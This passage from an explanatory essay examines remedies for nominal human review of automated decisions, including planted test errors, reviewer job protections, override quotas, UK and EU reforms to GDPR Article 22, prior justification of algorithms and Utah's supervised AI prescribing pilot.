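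The course might not help much either. Wrong advice misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training, and the bank employee who clears 400 refusals a day would still have only 72 seconds for each file.

The Act's penalties give firms more reason to comply. Breaking Article 26 can cost a firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). But deterring the lender would take a fine of about €15 million if the regulator had a 5% chance of catching it, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

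The Act also exempts a system for a listed use from the high-risk duties if it only does something minor, such as preparing a file for a person to assess. A maker might be tempted to describe its software that way. But the exemption never applies to software that profiles people, so the translator's bank could not claim it.

### Protecting reviewers who disagree

A reviewer with formal authority may still approve everything if she could be fired for disagreeing. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires companies that organise work through an app, such as Uber, to employ enough people to oversee their automated decisions and to give those people the authority to override the software. It also bars the companies from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising these reviewers for using that authority.

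The directive also requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review, and the company must reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

Job protection changes the reviewer's incentive but mostly not the firm's. It would have helped a naviHealth coordinator who risked discipline for departing from the software's forecast, if she had worked for a platform in Europe instead of an American insurer. She could have kept a patient in the nursing home for another week and challenged any punishment. It would not help the employee with 400 refusals a day to review, because his employer can prevent real review just by keeping the queue long, without threatening him.

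Employers can also reasonably object to this kind of protection. Ben, the invented reviewer who overturned 19 correct decisions and found one error, is exercising his authority just as Anna is. His employer needs to be able to retrain him or move him to other work. If it does, Ben can claim it is punishing him for overriding the software, and the employer will struggle to prove otherwise unless it has measured how often he is right.

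### Planting errors

A firm or regulator can measure that by planting known errors. Suppose a regulator gives the lender 200 files on invented applicants who deserve loans. Each file contains a debt that clearly belongs to somebody else, and the software refuses all 200. The lender mixes them into its reviewers' normal work over several months. The reviewers approve 30 of these applicants and confirm the other 170 refusals.

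Their catch rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. Chance affects the result, because the reviewers might have done slightly better or worse on another 200 files. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05

The reviewers' true catch rate for such errors is therefore probably between 10% and 20%. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points with 50 files and two and a half with 800.

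A regulator can recognise nominal review with a much smaller test. Suppose it plants 20 errors and requires the review team to catch at least ten. A team that catches 80% of such errors would fail less than once in 1,000 tests, and a team that catches 15% would pass even less often.

Planting errors in the files addresses the main weakness of oversight rules, which is that a careless reviewer is much harder to detect than a missing one. If planted errors raised the lender's chance of getting caught from 5% to 90%, the penalty needed to make meaningful review cheaper than nominal review would fall from $15.7 million to about $870,000. Preparing 200 test files at half an hour each would cost only $6,000 at the reviewers' wage.

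The regulator should also plant refusals that are correct. Otherwise a team could score 100% by approving everyone.

### Override quotas and minimum times

Regulators could instead require a minimum number of overrides or a minimum time per file. Both are easier to check, but neither measures whether the reviewer found any errors.

Suppose a rule required reviewers to reverse at least 1% of decisions. The lender's reviewers would have to reverse 1,000 of the software's 100,000 decisions, 1,250 of which are wrong. If they picked the 1,000 at random, they would correct about 12 errors and overturn about 988 correct decisions. They would meet the quota, but the number of wrong decisions would rise from 1,250 to about 2,225. If the software became accurate enough, even a careful reviewer might have to reverse some decisions she agreed with.

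A minimum review time is a better idea because it removes much of what a lender saves through nominal review. If the lender has to pay for ten minutes on every file, it may as well have its reviewers use them. But a reviewer can open six files at once, do something else for ten minutes and then confirm all six. The log will show ten minutes for each file, although the lender paid for only one-sixth of that time. Even if nobody cheats, a fixed minimum wastes time on easy files that reviewers could have spent on hard ones.

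Firms can game planted errors too. A lender that writes its own can make them obvious. Beck's participants caught far more misspelt figures than errors that required them to understand the rules, so a firm could raise its score considerably by planting more of the easy kind. Reviewers may also learn to recognise invented applicants, perhaps because their files are unusually tidy, and warn one another. Or the firm could train its staff to spot only false address matches.

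A regulator can make this harder by writing the test files itself, changing them often, and basing them on errors from real complaints. It also has to make sure that a missed error harms nobody. A refusal letter to an invented applicant does no harm, but a hospital that added a false result to a real patient's record would need a reliable way to remove it before another doctor acted on it.

Planting errors works best when the errors are factual, such as the translator's false debt, and less well where people disagree about what is fair. Even in hiring, though, a regulator could test whether a recruiter notices that the software has missed a degree or confused two candidates.

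### Letting firms automate openly

The reforms so far try to make the reviewer do more. Another approach is to stop requiring a reviewer in advance, so that a firm with no interest in real review has no reason to pretend to do it.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, says that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of GDPR Article 22 with four new articles from 5 February 2026. Firms may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, except where the decision involves sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards are much like the GDPR's and include the right to ask for a person to intervene.

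In November 2025 the European Commission proposed something similar for the EU as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which firms may automate decisions, and to clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were less keen. Their first draft, in February 2026, seemed to drop the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the Council's presidency restored part of them. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the April draft, says the draft keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But the accompanying recital, which guides interpretation, adopts the Commission's view of what is necessary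 for a contract.

| | General rule | Contract decisions that a person could also make |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 today | Automation forbidden, with exceptions | Unclear whether automation is "necessary" |
| Commission, November 2025 | Automation allowed in listed cases | Can be automated |
| Council draft, February 2026 | As today | As today |
| Council draft, April 2026 | Automation forbidden, with exceptions | Can count as "necessary" |
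| UK law since February 2026 | Automation allowed with safeguards, except with sensitive data | Can be automated |

For a lender, the April draft is closer to the British law than it looks. Under Article 22, uncertainty about the contract exception makes a nominal reviewer attractive, and the recital would remove most of that uncertainty. A lender could then automate its decisions openly and tell applicants how to ask for human review.

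The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. If that position keeps the April wording on Article 22, the member states and the Commission disagree more about the article's form than about what a bank may do. The European Parliament may resist, since its two lead committees published a joint draft in June that largely keeps an earlier committee draft's safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 could still change, because members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

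### Review for the people who ask

Open automation can make careful review profitable, because the people who ask for review are more likely than others to have been wrongly refused. Suppose 900 people ask the lender for a review, and the software was wrong about 300 of them. Reviewers who spend ten minutes on each request and catch 80% of the errors would correct 240 of them.

| Arrangement | Labour | Wrong decisions left |
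|---|---|---|
| Nominal review of every file | $16,700 | 1,250 |
| Careful review of every file | $1,000,000 | 250 |
| No review unless someone asks, then careful review | $9,000 | 1,010 |

At $200 per error, correcting 240 errors saves the lender $48,000, more than five times what the reviews cost. The lender would therefore review these requests carefully even if nobody enforced the rule, as long as more than about 6% of the people who ask have a good case. Giving each request ten seconds instead would save $8,850 in wages but lose the lender much more in business.

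The weakness, shown in the last column, is that more than 1,000 people would still have the wrong decision, mostly because they never asked for a review. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warns that the Commission's proposal could make automation the default in employment, credit and access to services, and turn human intervention into a "formal rather than meaningful safeguard". AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also objects that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban.

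Few patients appeal against insurance denials, so most people probably won't ask for a review. Those who don't ask may also be the ones a mistake would hurt most. An applicant who has time to write letters and understands credit files will do better under this system than one who doesn't.

How much protection the reform removes depends on what firms did under the old law. The translator loses nothing if her bank removes the man who only pressed a button, and she gains a clear right to a proper review. But she is worse off if the ban was the reason her bank kept experienced loan officers.

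The British law reduces the incentive to use a nominal reviewer but doesn't remove it. A decision falls outside the safeguards if a person was meaningfully involved, so a firm can save money by claiming that one was. At $10 per careful review, the lender's $16,700 nominal reviewer becomes the cheaper option once more than about 1,670 people a year ask for a review, so making reviews easier to request strengthens the incentive. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which might help if they were precise.

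Lawmakers could avoid the problem by giving people the same rights whether or not a person took part in the decision. The EU's consumer credit directive comes close to this, so a bank gains nothing under it by having an employee merely sign off on the software's decision. But the bank also gains nothing by having a loan officer review the decision carefully, and a broad rule could cover firms that use software only to add up an applicant's income.

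### Making institutions justify the system first

Ben Green wants to move the main check to before anyone uses the algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* sets out a process in two stages for government agencies:

1. The agency explains in writing why it should use an algorithm for this decision. If the algorithm would violate fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, the agency must not use it, even with a human overseer. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it has to show evidence that this oversight works.
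2. The agency publishes the justification, and can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

Under most oversight rules, an agency can promise that a caseworker will check the software and start using it the next day. Green's rule would require a city to test how well its caseworkers catch the software's mistakes before using it to flag benefit fraud. If they caught only 30 of 200 planted errors, the promise of a human check would count against the city's application.

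Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight or ban government algorithms, but a strict version of his test could block useful algorithms. He asks for evidence both that oversight is effective and that the algorithm improves human decisions. Software that far outperforms officials could fail this test because its overseers add nothing, which would leave people subject to the officials' mistakes. Green cites research in which algorithms made more accurate and consistent predictions than public servants.

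The written justification could also become a ritual, as Edelman and Power would expect. Consultants would soon sell templates, and a busy council might approve anything in the right format. Publication helps only if someone outside the agency has the time and skill to read what it publishes.

The idea is also harder to apply to private companies, since a bank's customers don't vote on its software. The AI Act takes a small step in this direction. Before using a high-risk credit-scoring system, a bank will have to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights, describe how human oversight will work and notify the authorities. The bank won't need evidence that its reviewers catch errors, and no one will have to approve the assessment.

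### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has tried a form of prior permission on a private company. Nolla Health's AI examines people with acne and prescribes treatment without a doctor's visit, from $4.99 a month. The pilot began in October 2026. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review by doctors:

- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
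- From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors check a sample every week.

A company can more easily afford careful review when it is temporary, because it pays for a doctor's full attention while the software is unproven and knows that the cost will fall. It also gains less from a doctor's signature when it can't use its terms of service to limit its own liability. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from doing so for harm from the AI's output. Nolla must follow the safety protocol it submitted, and every party has to sign any change to it. The agreement lasts twelve months and states that Utah does not endorse the technology.

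A few hundred patients may be too few to reveal a problem. Suppose that one prescription in 100 is wrong and the doctors catch half of the wrong ones. They would have a 61% chance of finding no errors among the first 100 patients (0.995 to the power of 100) and an 8% chance of finding none among the first 500. If they checked 20 prescriptions a week after that, they would find an error about once every ten weeks.

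Nolla would also like its doctors to find nothing, much as JPMorgan's traders wanted a quick approval. If the move to the next stage depends only on the number of patients, careless review gets the company there as fast as careful review. The state could correct this by planting errors. For example, it could add invented pregnant patients for whom the software has prescribed a treatment that pregnant women should avoid. Nolla would reach the next stage only if its doctors caught most of these errors.

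Acne is a relatively safe place to start, because a patient who gets a rash from the cream will notice within days and can stop using it, so a review after the fact still does some good. Such a review would come too late for a patient whose brain scan the software had wrongly cleared. A loan applicant who was wrongly refused could still get the money after a late review, but nobody would learn of the mistake unless she complained, so a low number of reported errors would be weak evidence that the software was accurate.

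### Which remedies has anyone tested?

Planted errors have the longest record, because airports have used them for decades. Software inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then displays whether the screener found it. This shows that a busy workplace can measure its reviewers' performance every day without stopping work.

Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Planting errors in a loan officer's queue would make errors less rare, which might help her catch the real ones.

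But reviewers who catch planted errors might still miss real ones. In 2015, undercover American officials reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had been seeing planted images for years. Some testers carried the items on their bodies rather than in bags, so the comparison is imperfect. A regulator that relied on planted loan files should occasionally send in a realistic applicant of its own, without warning the bank.

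The other remedies are either too new to judge or untried. Firms won't have to follow the AI Act's oversight duties for another year, and the deadline for protecting platform reviewers passed only this week. Several American cities, including San Francisco since 2019, require elected officials to approve surveillance technology before the police can use it. This is close to Green's second stage, but the cities don't require the police to show that their officers catch the technology's mistakes.

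Britain could produce useful evidence soonest because firms there have been free to automate openly for ten months. The ICO could ask a few hundred lenders and employers how many reviewers they employed before and after February 2026, how many people have asked for a review since, and how often reviewers changed the decision. It could then send the same 20 planted errors to firms that kept their reviewers and to firms that now review only on request.
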